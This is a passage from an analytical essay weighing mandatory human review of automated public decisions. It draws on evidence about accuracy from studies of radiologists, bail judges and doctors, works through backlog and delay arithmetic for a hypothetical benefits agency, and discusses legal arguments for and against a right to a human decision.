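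Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading although both came from the same X-ray. A benefits official could easily make the second error. An official who sees a payroll figure above the limit, and then sees that the software has denied the claim, may feel doubly sure, even if the software denied it because of that same figure. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, most cases should go to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction.

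Reviewers may also make bad overrides because they feel pressure to contribute something. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* reports the same pattern in baggage screening and face matching, and suggests that people who are legally responsible for a decision feel it is wrong merely to approve it. A mandate can add to that feeling, as can guidance that treats frequent agreement as rubber-stamping. The article still rejects removing people, because that would limit performance to the machine's level and give up the chance of people and machines doing better together. That is a good reason to look for better ways of working, but a mandate applies to the reviewers and working methods an agency has now.

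### Judges, doctors and current models

Bail decisions in a large city on the American east coast provide evidence from real cases. An algorithm predicts whether a defendant will commit misconduct, meaning missing court or being arrested again before trial, and recommends release or detention. Judges make the final decision and often override it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 also reports the 90% and 10% figures. The data start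 in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

By contrast, a randomised trial of another pretrial tool found that the judge was more accurate than the system. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found that showing a judge the tool's recommendations did not improve the accuracy of the judge's cash bail decisions, and that replacing the judge with the risk score or a large language model would have made the decisions less accurate. This fits the pooled experiments, which found gains when the reviewer was better than the system. The two studies cover different tools and different judges, so the first does not show that judges in general make good predictions worse. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and machine*, reviews this literature and finds that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects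 on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

With newer systems, the best evidence comes from doctors working on written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% with a large language model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a later trial in which 70 clinicians and a custom GPT system first diagnosed each case separately, and the system then set out where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians averaged 85% or 82%, depending on who went first, against 75% with traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the clinicians who used it. Working together this way apparently closed most of the gap between the clinicians and the AI, but there is no sign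 that it made them more accurate than the AI alone.

In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 physicians diagnosed the same 40 cases before and after seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Average accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-career physicians and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. These gains are a strong reason to give doctors the model, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show whether doctors using the model are more accurate than the model alone.

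*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, the kind an agency would be most inclined to send to a person. The researchers showed participants the model's two leading answers. Participants adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Even those who rejected a wrong suggestion found the right answer only 29% of the time. Where there are more than two possible answers, as when an official sets the amount of a payment, a reviewer who rejects a wrong output must still find the right one, so the simple break-even condition overstates how much the reviewer helps.

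Adding people clearly improved accuracy in at least one study, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), in which people answered questions in teams with AI systems. The people alone got slightly more than a third right, and the best AI on the team for each question got about three quarters right, but the teams got 81.7% right. A weaker human partner therefore doesn't always make a stronger machine less accurate. Only 7.7% of final answers differed from both AI responses, so the people contributed mostly by choosing between them. An official checking a single piece of software doesn't have two answers to choose between.

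There is little evidence on benefits staff themselves. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on access to American food benefits, mentions a randomised trial in which a chatbot helped caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbot was accurate. The trial supports giving caseworkers good tools, but it did not test how well caseworkers review decisions.

### Variation between reviewers

A review process can keep its average accuracy and still treat people unequally. Unwanted variation means that claims with the same facts get different decisions depending on who reviewed them or when.

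Suppose two officials at the example agency each review half of the year's claims, with the software's errors spread evenly between them. The first is strict and overturns only grants, 500 wrongful and 500 correct. The second is lenient and overturns only denials, 500 wrongful and 500 correct. Each official removes 500 errors and adds 500, so the agency still makes 5,000 mistakes a year and its accuracy figures don't change. But the strict official grants 68% of claims and the lenient one 72%. If both had reviewed all 100,000 claims, they would have disagreed about 4,000 of them.

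The outcome of a claim can depend on which official happens to review it. Two women who each worked a month of overtime just before losing their jobs could file identical claims, and the software would deny both. The strict official would confirm one denial, while the lenient official would disregard the overtime and grant the other claim.

Angelova and colleagues found this kind of variation among bail judges. They built a model to predict each group of judges' release decisions from the information on file. The most skilled judges did better than the model's predictions of their decisions, which suggests that they added useful knowledge, while the less skilled judges did worse, which suggests that they added noise. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the less skilled judges became much more likely to detain low-risk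 defendants, with no detectable change in misconduct.

Reviewers also differ in how far they follow a system. Alex Albright, a researcher at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that because of this variation, recommendations to be lenient unintentionally widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. Judges also respond to how a system presents its output. *Who decides?* (McKay 2025) reports that adding recommendations changed judges' bail decisions even though the algorithm's predictions stayed the same.

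Software that applies fixed rules avoids this inconsistency, because it gives the same answer to the same data. But people in identical circumstances can still get different answers if the software has the wrong facts about one of them, as with the woman whose payroll record was misread and a neighbour in the same position. Consistency can also spread a mistake. If the overtime rule is bad, the software refuses everyone it affects, whereas a lenient official would approve some of them, so those claimants would sensibly prefer to take their chances with an official. Changing the rule would help all of them, so the variation among officials is worth having only until the agency does so.

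### What reverses the result

Defenders of review can point out that reviewers often have information the system lacks. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists became more accurate when given the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use, but not when given the AI's predictions. The bail judges who beat the algorithm also appear to have done so by using information it lacked. In a survey, they attached more importance than the other judges to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, none of which the algorithm considered.

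An agency can use such knowledge by giving reviewers a narrow task. Suppose again that faulty payroll matching causes 1,000 of the example agency's wrongful denials, and that officials may override the software only when the pay slips contradict the record. If they correct 800 of those denials but introduce 95 errors by misreading the slips in 0.1% of the correct decisions, total errors fall from 5,000 to 4,295. The officials correct only 16% of all errors, about half as many as the harmful reviewer in the earlier table, but they are 160 times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one.

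Extra information does not help everyone who has it. The less skilled judges also knew things that the algorithm did not, and they gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race than the skilled judges did. It is also hard to tell in advance who will use extra information well, because the two groups had similar demographics, politics and years of experience. The one notable difference was that the skilled judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

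A more technical objection is that nobody may know which decisions were right. A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, so a court never learns whether detaining that person was a mistake. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Benefits offices have it too, because an overpayment may be discovered later, while an eligible person who was refused may never return. Suppose the example agency discovers all 2,000 of its wrongful grants but only 600 of its 3,000 wrongful denials. It would record 2,600 errors and calculate a threshold of about 37, when the true threshold is 19. Managers would then dismiss an official with a ratio of 30, even though that official reduces errors by 550 a year.

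Angelova and colleagues dealt with the problem by using the court's near-random assignment of cases to judges, which gave the judges similar defendants. Among people with risk scores below a given cutoff, they measured how misconduct changed from stricter judges to more lenient ones. They then extended that pattern to estimate what would have happened if judges had released everyone below the cutoff. They repeated this for many cutoffs and compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, to avoid mistaking strictness for lack of skill. Different ways of extending the pattern and different definitions of misconduct gave similar results. The finding would reverse if the detained defendants were much riskier than the estimate implies. It could also fail if judges were rightly pursuing aims other than preventing misconduct, although the law in that city does not allow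 them to.

Agarwal and colleagues instead judged accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, who diagnosed every patient. This standard covers all patients, including those whom a doctor would have sent home without further tests. But it measures agreement with experts, so a model that was right when all five were wrong would score worse. The experts also saw clinical histories that the model never had. Both features favour the radiologists being tested, but the model still beat 78% of them, so a fairer standard would probably strengthen the case against routine review in that setting.

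The last objection is that students and online workers are poor stand-ins for officials. It has some support, since Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did. In their 2024 review, though, the type of participant made no significant difference, and the radiologists and bail judges were professionals doing familiar work. Using professionals as reviewers reverses the result when they are better than the system, or when they have facts it lacks and the skill to use them. Sele and Chugunova suggest that expertise could even do harm in a task like theirs, because experts might have relied less on the recommendations and so made worse predictions.

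## Delay, backlog and lost access caused by mandatory review

The break-even test measures whether decisions are correct but doesn't account for how long claimants wait. Critics of mandates count the wait as a separate harm. Each review takes staff time, so cases queue when an agency has too few staff to review them all. Many people in the queue were eligible on the day they applied. If an official grants such a claim after four months, the agency's accuracy figures count the decision as correct and leave out the delay.

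### How a 20-minute check becomes a 41-day wait

Suppose the law requires an official to check every claim at the example agency, and each check takes 20 minutes. Checking 100,000 claims a year takes 33,333 hours. Each reviewer has about 1,500 hours a year for the work, so the agency needs just over 22 reviewers. If it has 20, they check 90,000 claims, and 10,000 are still waiting at the end of the year. A claim filed then waits about 41 days while the reviewers work through the backlog. If staffing and the number of claims stay the same, 20,000 claims are waiting after two years, and a new claim waits about 81 days.

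| Reviewers | Claims they can clear in a year | Waiting after one year | Wait for a new claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90,000 | 10,000 | 41 days |
| 21 | 94,500 | 5,500 | 21 days |
| 22 | 99,000 | 1,000 | 4 days |
| 23 | 103,500 | 0 | None |

Over the first year with 20 reviewers, the queue grows from zero to 10,000 claims, so on average 5,000 are waiting. The software would have correctly granted 68% of them on the first day, so review makes those claimants wait a combined 3,400 years for their money.

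Review also prevents some wrongful denials. The more helpful reviewer in the break-even table, who corrects 30% of errors and spoils 1% of correct decisions, prevents about 200 among the 90,000 claims cleared. Even if each of those 200 people would otherwise have gone ten years without the benefit, review spares them about 2,000 years without it and adds 3,400 years of waiting for other claimants. The comparison is crude, because most of the 3,400 years consists of waits of a few weeks, which may be less harmful than a few people going without for a decade, and because an agency that backdates payments makes up for part of the loss. It also leaves out some wrongful grants that review stops.

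On a fixed budget, a law that requires careful review results in either long waits or careless review. At 30 minutes a claim, the same 20 reviewers clear 60,000 claims and leave 40,000, while at 18 minutes they clear all 100,000. Managers can therefore always shorten a backlog by cutting the time spent on each claim, and if they keep cutting, they end up with the 30-second signature that Green objects to.

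The Swedish Enforcement Authority, which collects debts and has automated most of the process, has a similar problem. According to the Swedish National Audit Office's *Long processing times for debt recovery* (2026), manual steps that take only a few minutes can lengthen cases by weeks or months. Almost half of all payment orders go to a process server for delivery by hand, and the first attempt often comes several months later. The auditors also found legal shortcomings in a high proportion of cases, and signs that haste had caused some of the errors. The audit supports the point that short manual tasks can cause long delays, but it doesn't show whether human review is worthwhile, because the tasks involved deliveries and incomplete applications rather than reviews of automated decisions.

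### People who never reach the service

Some people give up rather than wait, or never start. The best-known evidence comes from diabetic eye disease, which can cause blindness if it isn't caught early. Guidelines recommend regular eye examinations, but many young patients don't go. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports the randomised ACCESS trial of 164 patients aged 8 to 21. In one group, 81 patients had their eyes photographed during a diabetes appointment, and software that regulators had approved for adults made the diagnosis without a doctor reading the images. The other 83 received a referral to an eye specialist and a scripted talk on why the examination mattered. Within six months, all 81 patients in the software group had completed an examination, compared with 18 of the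 82 patients (22%) whose results counted in the other group.

The 100% figure partly reflects the study's design, since patients were examined during a visit they were already making. An eye doctor on site might have achieved nearly the same rate. Of the 25 patients the software flagged, 16 (64%) went on to see a specialist, compared with the same 22% of the referral group. But the 25 knew that a test had found something, while the others had only general advice to go. Some of the 25 were probably healthy, because a specialist who checked the images estimated that the software wrongly flagged about one healthy patient in five. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with Digital Diagnostics, which makes the device.

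ACCESS therefore measures the value of an examination on the spot. A trial in Rwanda called RAIDERS comes much closer to measuring the effect of a compulsory human check. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that the same software screened all 827 patients and flagged 275, whom the researchers then randomised. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) explains that one group got the software's result immediately, while the other waited three to five days for people to grade the images and then heard by text message and phone. In the immediate group, 51.5% went to their referral appointment, against 39.6% in the group that waited.

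Waiting a few days for a human grader led to about 12 fewer attended appointments for every 100 patients. The result is statistically fragile (*p* = 0.048), and a few patients behaving differently would have made it non-significant. Attendance also does not show whether the graders corrected any false alarms. However, the delayed group got phone reminders, which should have narrowed the gap.

Leigh and colleagues pooled RAIDERS and ACCESS with four weaker, non-randomised studies and found that AI-assisted screening raised attendance by 24 percentage points. They rate the certainty of the evidence as low because the results varied widely. The gains were largest, at 37 and 42 points, where clinics had previously told every diabetic patient to see a specialist, and roughly 12 to 24 points where people already graded the images. Most of the effect in ACCESS probably comes from replacing a referral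 that four in five patients ignored. Leigh and colleagues also point out that human graders could give results on the spot, but usually don't.

Criminal records are a larger-scale example. Many American states allow people to have old convictions cleared, or expunged, but traditionally each person has to apply and complete a burdensome procedure. In Prescott and Starr's (2021) *Expungement of Criminal Convictions*, a statewide study of Michigan, only 6.5% of eligible people had obtained clearance within five years of becoming eligible. Pennsylvania adopted automatic clearing in 2018, followed by Utah, California and New Jersey in 2019 and Michigan in 2020. Under these laws the state finds the eligible records and clears them without an application. Lobel's (2024) *Automation Rights*, which argues for a legal duty to automate where machines do better, includes record clearing among its examples.

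The Michigan figure is strong evidence against making people apply, and much weaker evidence against human review. A state could have software list the eligible records and a clerk check each one, which would still remove most of the burden. But the clerk would then have to check all 1,000 eligible cases instead of the 65 where people applied, about 15 times the old workload. A review that was manageable when few people applied could become the new bottleneck.

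During the pandemic, the US Paycheck Protection Program guaranteed loans to small businesses that kept their workers on. Private lenders carried no credit risk but chose which firms to serve. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) found that Black-owned firms got their loans mainly from online lenders with automated processing, especially in areas with high racial animus. NBER's *Racial Disparities in Paycheck Protection Program Lending* (2021), a summary of an earlier version, reports that these firms were least likely to get loans from small and mid-sized banks, where lending depended most on subjective judgement.

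Online lenders and banks have different customers, so a difference in their lending to Black-owned firms proves little by itself. It is more persuasive that traditional banks lent more to these firms under the US Paycheck Protection Program after automating their own processing. Howell and colleagues conclude that differences in application behaviour, banking relationships, firm performance or fraud rates cannot fully explain their results.

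According to the study, automation helped by making smaller loans possible, extending banks' geographic reach and removing human bias from decisions. The first involves the same problem the example agency faces. A manual check takes about as long for a small loan as for a large one, so a bank with too few staff has reason to serve large borrowers first. However, the study compares automated with manual processing, not automated decisions with and without a reviewer. Lenders also lost nothing by approving a bad PPP loan, so the programme is a poor guide to ordinary credit.

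### Processing times in public agencies

Swedish agencies have automated routine decisions since the 1970s. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020) surveyed 13 agencies that made 148 million decisions in 2019, 121 million of them fully automated and none using AI. It looked closely at parental benefit, personal income tax and learner drivers' permits, and concluded that people got decisions faster without higher administrative costs, though it could attribute a cost saving to automation only for parental benefit. Sweden is therefore good evidence that automation without routine review is quick. But the auditors also found that the agencies checked too few high-risk cases by hand and rarely followed up whether automated decisions were correct, so the agencies didn't know how many were wrong.

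The best-documented backlog under mandatory review is in US disability benefits. Examiners in state offices decide the claims, and the law generally requires a doctor or psychologist to complete the medical part. The government has partly suspended this requirement, so the case shows how mandatory review affects a backlog. It doesn't show how well people check software, because the doctors and psychologists are reviewing other people's work.

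In January 2025 the Social Security Administration's *Temporary Instructions* put the backlog of initial claims at more than 1.12 million. It attributed long processing times partly to the medical review requirement combined with a shortage of doctors and psychologists to do the reviews. Until January 2027, experienced examiners may grant an adult's claim without a doctor's review if it rests on physical impairments alone and the decision is fully favourable. Every denial still needs medical review. The Social Security Administration (2025) told claimants' lawyers in a slide presentation that the change was meant to shorten processing times and help reduce the backlog.

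The Social Security Administration's *70th Anniversary of the Social Security Disability Insurance Program* (2026) reports that more than 150,000 cases were expedited under the waiver and that initial decisions arrived 40 days sooner than in January 2025. The Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says* (2026) puts the backlog at 1.27 million in June 2024 and 830,000 in early 2026. Part of that drop came before the waiver, which began about six months into that period.

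The waiver covered about 4% of the roughly 3.4 million claims that the Social Security Administration decided in the 18 months to July 2026, assuming it kept to its fiscal 2025 rate of 2.3 million a year. Those claims alone could not have produced the 40-day fall in the average, because each would have had to finish some 900 days sooner, which is far longer than the whole process took. The waiver could also have sped up other claims by freeing doctors' time, and a small cut in workload can shorten a queue considerably. At the example agency, exempting 4% of claims from review would cut the backlog after a year from 10,000 to 6,000. But the Social Security Administration also reports that examiners were clearing 13% more cases a week, and its figures don't separate the effect of this increase from that of the waiver.

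Results since then have been mixed. IBTimes UK's *Social Security Disability Backlog Grew by 58,000* (2026) reports 911,000 initial claims pending on 30 September 2026, about 26,000 more than a year earlier, with the waiver still in force. Initial decisions took 185 days on average, 24 days fewer than the year before. Over the same 12 months, the number of people waiting for a hearing after a denial rose from about 281,000 to 358,000, so some of the waiting may have moved to a later stage.

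### Faster denials and the use of saved time

Removing review also speeds up wrongful denials. The woman with the misread payroll record would get her denial on the first day instead of the forty-first. With review, if the reviewer catches 30% of errors, she has a 30% chance of a correct grant and a 70% chance of the same denial after 41 days. An early denial is better for her if she challenges it and the agency answers quickly, but worse if she gives up.

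The argument from delay is weaker when the software proposes to stop a benefit that somebody already receives. That person keeps the money while the case waits for review, so the delay that hurts a new claimant protects her. Critics can therefore cite delay as a reason not to review new grants, but it gives them very little reason to oppose reviewing terminations. The American waiver is consistent with this, since it covers neither denials nor the periodic reviews of people already on benefits.

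Another objection is that the time saved may not be spent on hard cases. Twenty reviewers at the example agency work 30,000 hours a year, enough to spend an hour with each of the 30,000 people whose claims the software denies, but a finance ministry might prefer to cut their posts. Nordesjö, Ulmestig and Scaramuzzino (2024), in *Saving time for activation or relationships?*, interviewed 17 managers and professionals in two Swedish municipalities that had automated decisions on social assistance. The time saved stayed in the service, where staff used it to handle more applications or spend longer with clients, but the interviewees did not think automation improved the service's quality. Two municipalities can't show what is typical, and the 2020 Swedish audit warned that agencies had too often given manual checks and follow-up a low priority.

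Even where an agency keeps the savings, claimants get their decisions sooner. Critics of review often promise that automation will free officials for difficult cases. The objection undermines that promise, but not the argument about delay.

### Separating the mandate from the budget

Three more reviewers would eliminate the example agency's queue, so a defender of review can fairly blame the delay on the decision to fund only 20. Evidence from the US gives this argument considerable support. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Disability Determination Service's 21 Percent Productivity Decrease* (2025) found that an 81% increase in processing times coincided with the loss of key staff. Examiners left at an average rate of 19% a year, and the number of pending cases rose by 96%. The Social Security Advisory Board (2025) estimates that almost a third of examiners lack the experience to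 be fully productive, because learning the job takes more than two years.

Claimants' lawyers do not think money fully explains the delays. Their association, NOSSCR (2023), wrote to the agency's new head that average processing times had risen from about 110 days in 2013–2018 to 217 in 2023. Yet the number of disability insurance claims sent for review had fallen by 37% between 2010 and 2022, far more than staffing or funding. NOSSCR blames procedure, especially "reconsideration", a second look that claimants can request after a denial. It says this takes up half the processing time at the early stages and leaves more than 90% of findings unchanged. NOSSCR is an interested party, and it does not consider that an office can keep its headcount and still slow down if new recruits replace experienced staff. Still, its figures make it hard to believe that extra posts alone would have prevented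 the delay.

Better records would help to settle such disputes. The Mississippi PEER Committee's *A Review of Disability Determination Services* separates the time an examiner has a case from the total. In August 2025 the average case took 272 days. An examiner had it for about 125 of them, and nobody was assigned to it for the other 147 or so. An agency with a review mandate could likewise record how many minutes its reviewers work on a case, how many days the case waits in the queue, and how many days are lost passing it between desks. Hiring would shorten the queue but do little about the time lost in handovers, which the mandate would cause at any level of funding.

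Dividing a case's total time into stages shows where it waited, but not how long it would have waited without the review rule. Researchers can estimate that only where the rule changed but funding did not. The Social Security Administration's *Modifications to the Disability Determination Procedures* describes one such test in the United States, the "single decisionmaker" programme. Examiners in 19 states and Guam could decide most initial claims without a doctor's signature until a 2015 law ended the arrangement. Ten of those states combined this change with another redesign of the process. The other nine and Guam changed only the signature rule, so comparing their waiting times with those of states outside the programme, before and after the test, would give the cleaner estimate.

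The current waiver allows a second comparison. States must show that they tried to recruit doctors before they use it, so those that use it are probably short of doctors, and comparing them with other states would confuse the effect of the waiver with the effect of the shortage. A better design would compare claims within one state. Among adults, the waiver can help only those claiming for physical conditions, and mental claims go to psychologists whose workload it doesn't lighten. If physical claims sped up under the waiver and mental claims didn't, the review rule was delaying the physical claims.

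A benefits office could go further and run a trial like RAIDERS. The example agency could send a random half of its software's grants to claimants at once and hold the other half for review, with the same staff and budget. It would learn how much sooner people got paid without review, how many withdrew or reapplied while they waited, and how many wrongful grants the reviewers stopped. It could then repeat the trial with 23 reviewers instead of 20. Any part of the delay that disappeared would be due to the budget, and the rest would be due to the mandate.

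## A right to a human decision or a right to a good one

A test of that kind might show that the example agency's software decides claims faster and more accurately than its reviewers. Many people would still want an official to decide. They may think the state owes a claimant a human decision, whatever the error rates, just as it owes a defendant a trial.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American law professor Aziz Huq tests four justifications for such a right and finds that none of them supports it in general. He considers governments that use machine learning, software that finds patterns in past cases, to make large numbers of decisions on matters such as welfare and bail. People design, train and test this software, so every decision involves humans to some extent. A right to a human decision must therefore mean a right to human judgement after the software has classified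 a particular person.

### Huq's four justifications

Huq rejects the argument that people should make these decisions because they are more accurate. American courts, Huq argues, don't promise each person a correct result. They require procedures that keep the risk of error acceptably low across all cases, and they accept that juries applying the "reasonable doubt" standard will convict some innocent people. That standard favors software when it makes fewer mistakes than people do. Huq cites a study of domestic violence cases that estimated machine predictions could cut the share of repeat offenders among released defendants from 20% to 10%. The bail studies described earlier had mixed results, so Huq's argument holds for some tools and not for others.

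Another justification is that people should take part in decisions about themselves. Huq doubts that facing an official is always more dignified than facing a machine, because a claimant may have to expose their failings to a powerful stranger who dislikes them. He mentions users of an automated therapy program who found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. His point is useful, but those users chose the program, while benefits claimants rarely choose how an agency treats them.

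Participation also lets people supply facts. Huq describes Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when "one conscientious human being" looked into it. Huq has three replies to this argument. First, reviewers who correct some mistakes like this one will introduce mistakes in other cases, and he doubts that the people with good reasons would be the ones to appeal. Second, many programmes apply closed rules, so a new argument from the claimant can't change the result. Third, if the software lacks a relevant fact, the agency should add that fact for everyone instead of correcting one case.

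The reply about closed rules doesn't address Taylor's complaint. A fixed income limit leaves no room for argument about the limit, but the software can still apply it to the wrong woman's income. Often only the claimant knows this has happened. She needs a way to correct the record, but the software could then decide her claim again.

Another worry is that software judges people by what others like them have done. Huq answers that officials generalise too, and that governments rely on evidence about whole populations when they require seat belts or vaccines. He sees no obvious objection to using such evidence for predictions. He takes the worry more seriously when the state has to establish what someone did, and adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith in which a laptop shows a blue screensaver 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, guesses that the screen is blue, while a friend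 walks past and sees that it is. Both are probably right, but only the friend's belief depends on what is on the screen.

Suppose the example agency accused a claimant of fraud because 90% of people with her profile had committed it. The agency would accuse her whatever she had done, so the accusation would give her no reason to be honest. Huq argues that deterrence is the state's interest and that its loss gives the individual no ground to object, but a person punished for other people's conduct plainly has a complaint of her own. He is more convincing when he adds that software can use evidence about an individual and officials can rely on statistics. The claimant's complaint is therefore a reason to require evidence about her, whether an official or software weighs it.

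Huq's last group of justifications concerns effects on others. Human decisions can slow a government down, guard against blind faith in machines, limit the concentration of power and let the law develop through new cases. He accepts that these effects may justify keeping people in some processes, such as the use of drones that could kill without a human operator. But an individual right protects the public only when scattered people happen to use it, and people who depend on an agency are badly placed to restrain that agency.

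### What a well-calibrated decision is

Huq tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human decision. At a minimum, the software must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry standards of performance. He also wants the right to include due process, privacy and equality.

Statisticians use "calibrated" more narrowly. An estimate is calibrated if events given a 40% chance happen 40% of the time. Suppose the example agency's software estimates each claimant's chance of being eligible, and denies the 30,000 claims with the lowest estimates:

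| Estimated chance that the claimant is eligible | Claims denied | Eligible people among them |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 25,000 | 1,000 |
| 40% | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Total | 30,000 | 3,000 |

These estimates are calibrated, because 1,000 is 4% of 25,000 and 2,000 is 40% of 5,000. If the software had given the 5,000 people a 10% chance instead, it would have denied the same claims and made the same mistakes. But managers would have expected 500 wrongful denials in that group instead of the actual 2,000, so they would have trusted those denials too much.

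Calibration is not enough on its own. Software that gave every claimant a 71% chance of being eligible would be perfectly calibrated, since 71,000 of the 100,000 are eligible, but useless for deciding who gets paid. Calibrated software can also make far more mistakes about one group than another. For example, software might assess 1,000 salaried and 1,000 self-employed claimants and grant 700 claims in each group, 680 of them correctly. It denies the other 300 in each group, giving each salaried person it denies a 4% chance of being eligible and each self-employed person it denies a 40% chance, because self-employed people's records are patchier. If both estimates are right, it wrongly denies 12 salaried people and 120 self-employed ones. An eligible self-employed person then has a 15% chance of being denied, compared with less than 2% for an eligible salaried person.

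Huq agrees that unequal errors raise serious concerns. He notes that an agency generally can't equalise every measure of error between groups at once, and that human officials can produce the same inequality while making more mistakes overall. So the remedy in this example is to get better records for self-employed people.

His broader standard covers such problems, but it is loose, because poor software meets the industry's standard if most agencies buy it. A claimant would also struggle to show that the agency had breached her right, because she sees only her own decision, and calibration can be judged only across thousands. The right therefore offers little protection unless someone with access to the results tests the system.

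### Lobel's duty to automate

Lobel goes further than Huq. She wants the law to recognise both a right to demand automation and a duty to deploy it where it outperforms people, and in some circumstances to prohibit human intervention. Legislators, she argues, ask what might go wrong with a machine and rarely ask what already goes wrong without it. She would compare the two on six axes, which would look something like this at the example agency:

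| Axis | Comparison at the example agency |
|---|---|
| Performance | The software makes 5,000 mistakes a year, and unaided officials make 8,000 |
| Scalability and access | The software can decide every claim on the first day, while 20 reviewers build up a queue |
| Opacity and explainability | The software can show which figure exceeded the limit. An official can answer questions, but may give a reason that wasn't the real one |
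| Traceability and detection of failures | A log can identify every claim that a faulty rule affected, whereas officials' mistakes leave less of a pattern |
| Learning and improvement | One repair to the payroll matching prevents 1,000 wrongful denials a year, while managers have to retrain officials one by one |
| Liability | A signature identifies the official, but the agency and the vendor can blame each other for the software |

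The software does better on most of these axes, though mainly because the example agency's program applies simple rules. A model trained on millions of past claims might be more accurate but much harder to explain. Lobel doesn't say how to weigh one axis against another, which matters a lot if the result can trigger a legal duty.

Her best precedent comes from aviation. Aircraft may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the crew uses the autopilot. So regulators have already required automation in a dangerous setting because it is more precise. But the rule only requires the crew to use the autopilot, and the pilots stay in the cockpit.

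Some of her other evidence is weaker. She cites an official American estimate that human error causes 94% of serious crashes, but that figure doesn't measure how many crashes automated cars would cause in the same conditions. She also says that tools like COMPAS, the software in the *Loomis* case, reduce overall racial bias, but the evidence on bail is too mixed to support such a confident conclusion. She is right to separate safety from employment. When California legislators voted to require human safety operators in self-driving trucks, supporters defended the bill both as a safety measure and as protection for the state's 60,000 truckers. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2023 and a nearly identical bill in 2024. Lawmakers who want to protect jobs can argue for that openly, without claiming that the driver makes the truck safer.

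Cary Coglianese, an American scholar of regulation, takes a more moderate position in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024). He endorses Huq's analysis and argues that people should be able to insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. He thinks calls for a right to a human decision may one day give way to calls for a right to a machine decision. As evidence that people don't always prefer a human, he cites eBay's automated system for resolving disputes. Customers who have used it are more inclined to return to eBay than customers who never had a dispute. That is encouraging, but a benefits claimant who dislikes an automated system usually can't go elsewhere, as an eBay customer can.

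A right to the better decision depends on people agreeing about what makes a decision better. They agree that a tax refund should be correct, but they disagree about whether a parole decision is better when it prevents more crime or when it responds to the prisoner's efforts to change.

### The double standard against machines

Critics of the right to a human decision suspect that much of its appeal comes from prejudice against machines. Woods, in *Robophobia*, argues that people tolerate enormous risks from one another and almost none from machines. After an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the governor shut the programme down. Crashes by human drivers killed 1,010 people in the state that year, and he announced no special change of policy in response.

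The comparison is weaker than it looks because ordinary cars covered vastly more miles than Uber's few test vehicles, so deaths should be compared per mile rather than in total. Woods does give a rate for Tesla, which reported one accident for every 3.34 million miles driven with its driver-assistance features on, against a national average of one crash per 492,000 miles. But these are the company's own figures, a human was supervising the car, and drivers may use the features mostly on easier roads.

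His medical evidence is better. In several studies, patients preferred a human provider even when told that the human was less effective than the machine, and some were willing to pay significantly more. According to Huq, the city of Flint, Michigan, had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes but gave it up in 2018 under pressure from residents. The city went back to human judgement, which found defective pipes far less often.

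In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) argue that preferring a human decider appears to be a mistake when the algorithm performs better, may or may not be one when nobody knows which is better, and seems right when people do better. One cause they list for this preference is "asymmetrical forgiveness", or reacting more strongly to an algorithm's error than to a person's.

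It is reasonable to react more strongly to a machine's error than to a person's. If an official misreads one payroll record, that is little evidence about how the next claim will be handled. If the software misreads one because of a faulty matching rule, it will misread others in the same way. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) makes a similar point about hiring. An applicant whom one manager underrates may impress another, but a widely used algorithm that underrates her can shut her out of job after job. One machine error is therefore stronger evidence of a wider fault than one human error is. It justifies finding and repairing the fault, and sometimes suspending the system in the meantime, but not going back permanently to officials who make more mistakes.

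### The defenders' case

Several defenders of human judgement argue for it on grounds other than accuracy. The computer scientist Reuben Binns appeals to individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each person's case on its own merits instead of generalising from other people's. Software that learns from past cases can only generalise, so he concludes that individual justice requires human judgement.

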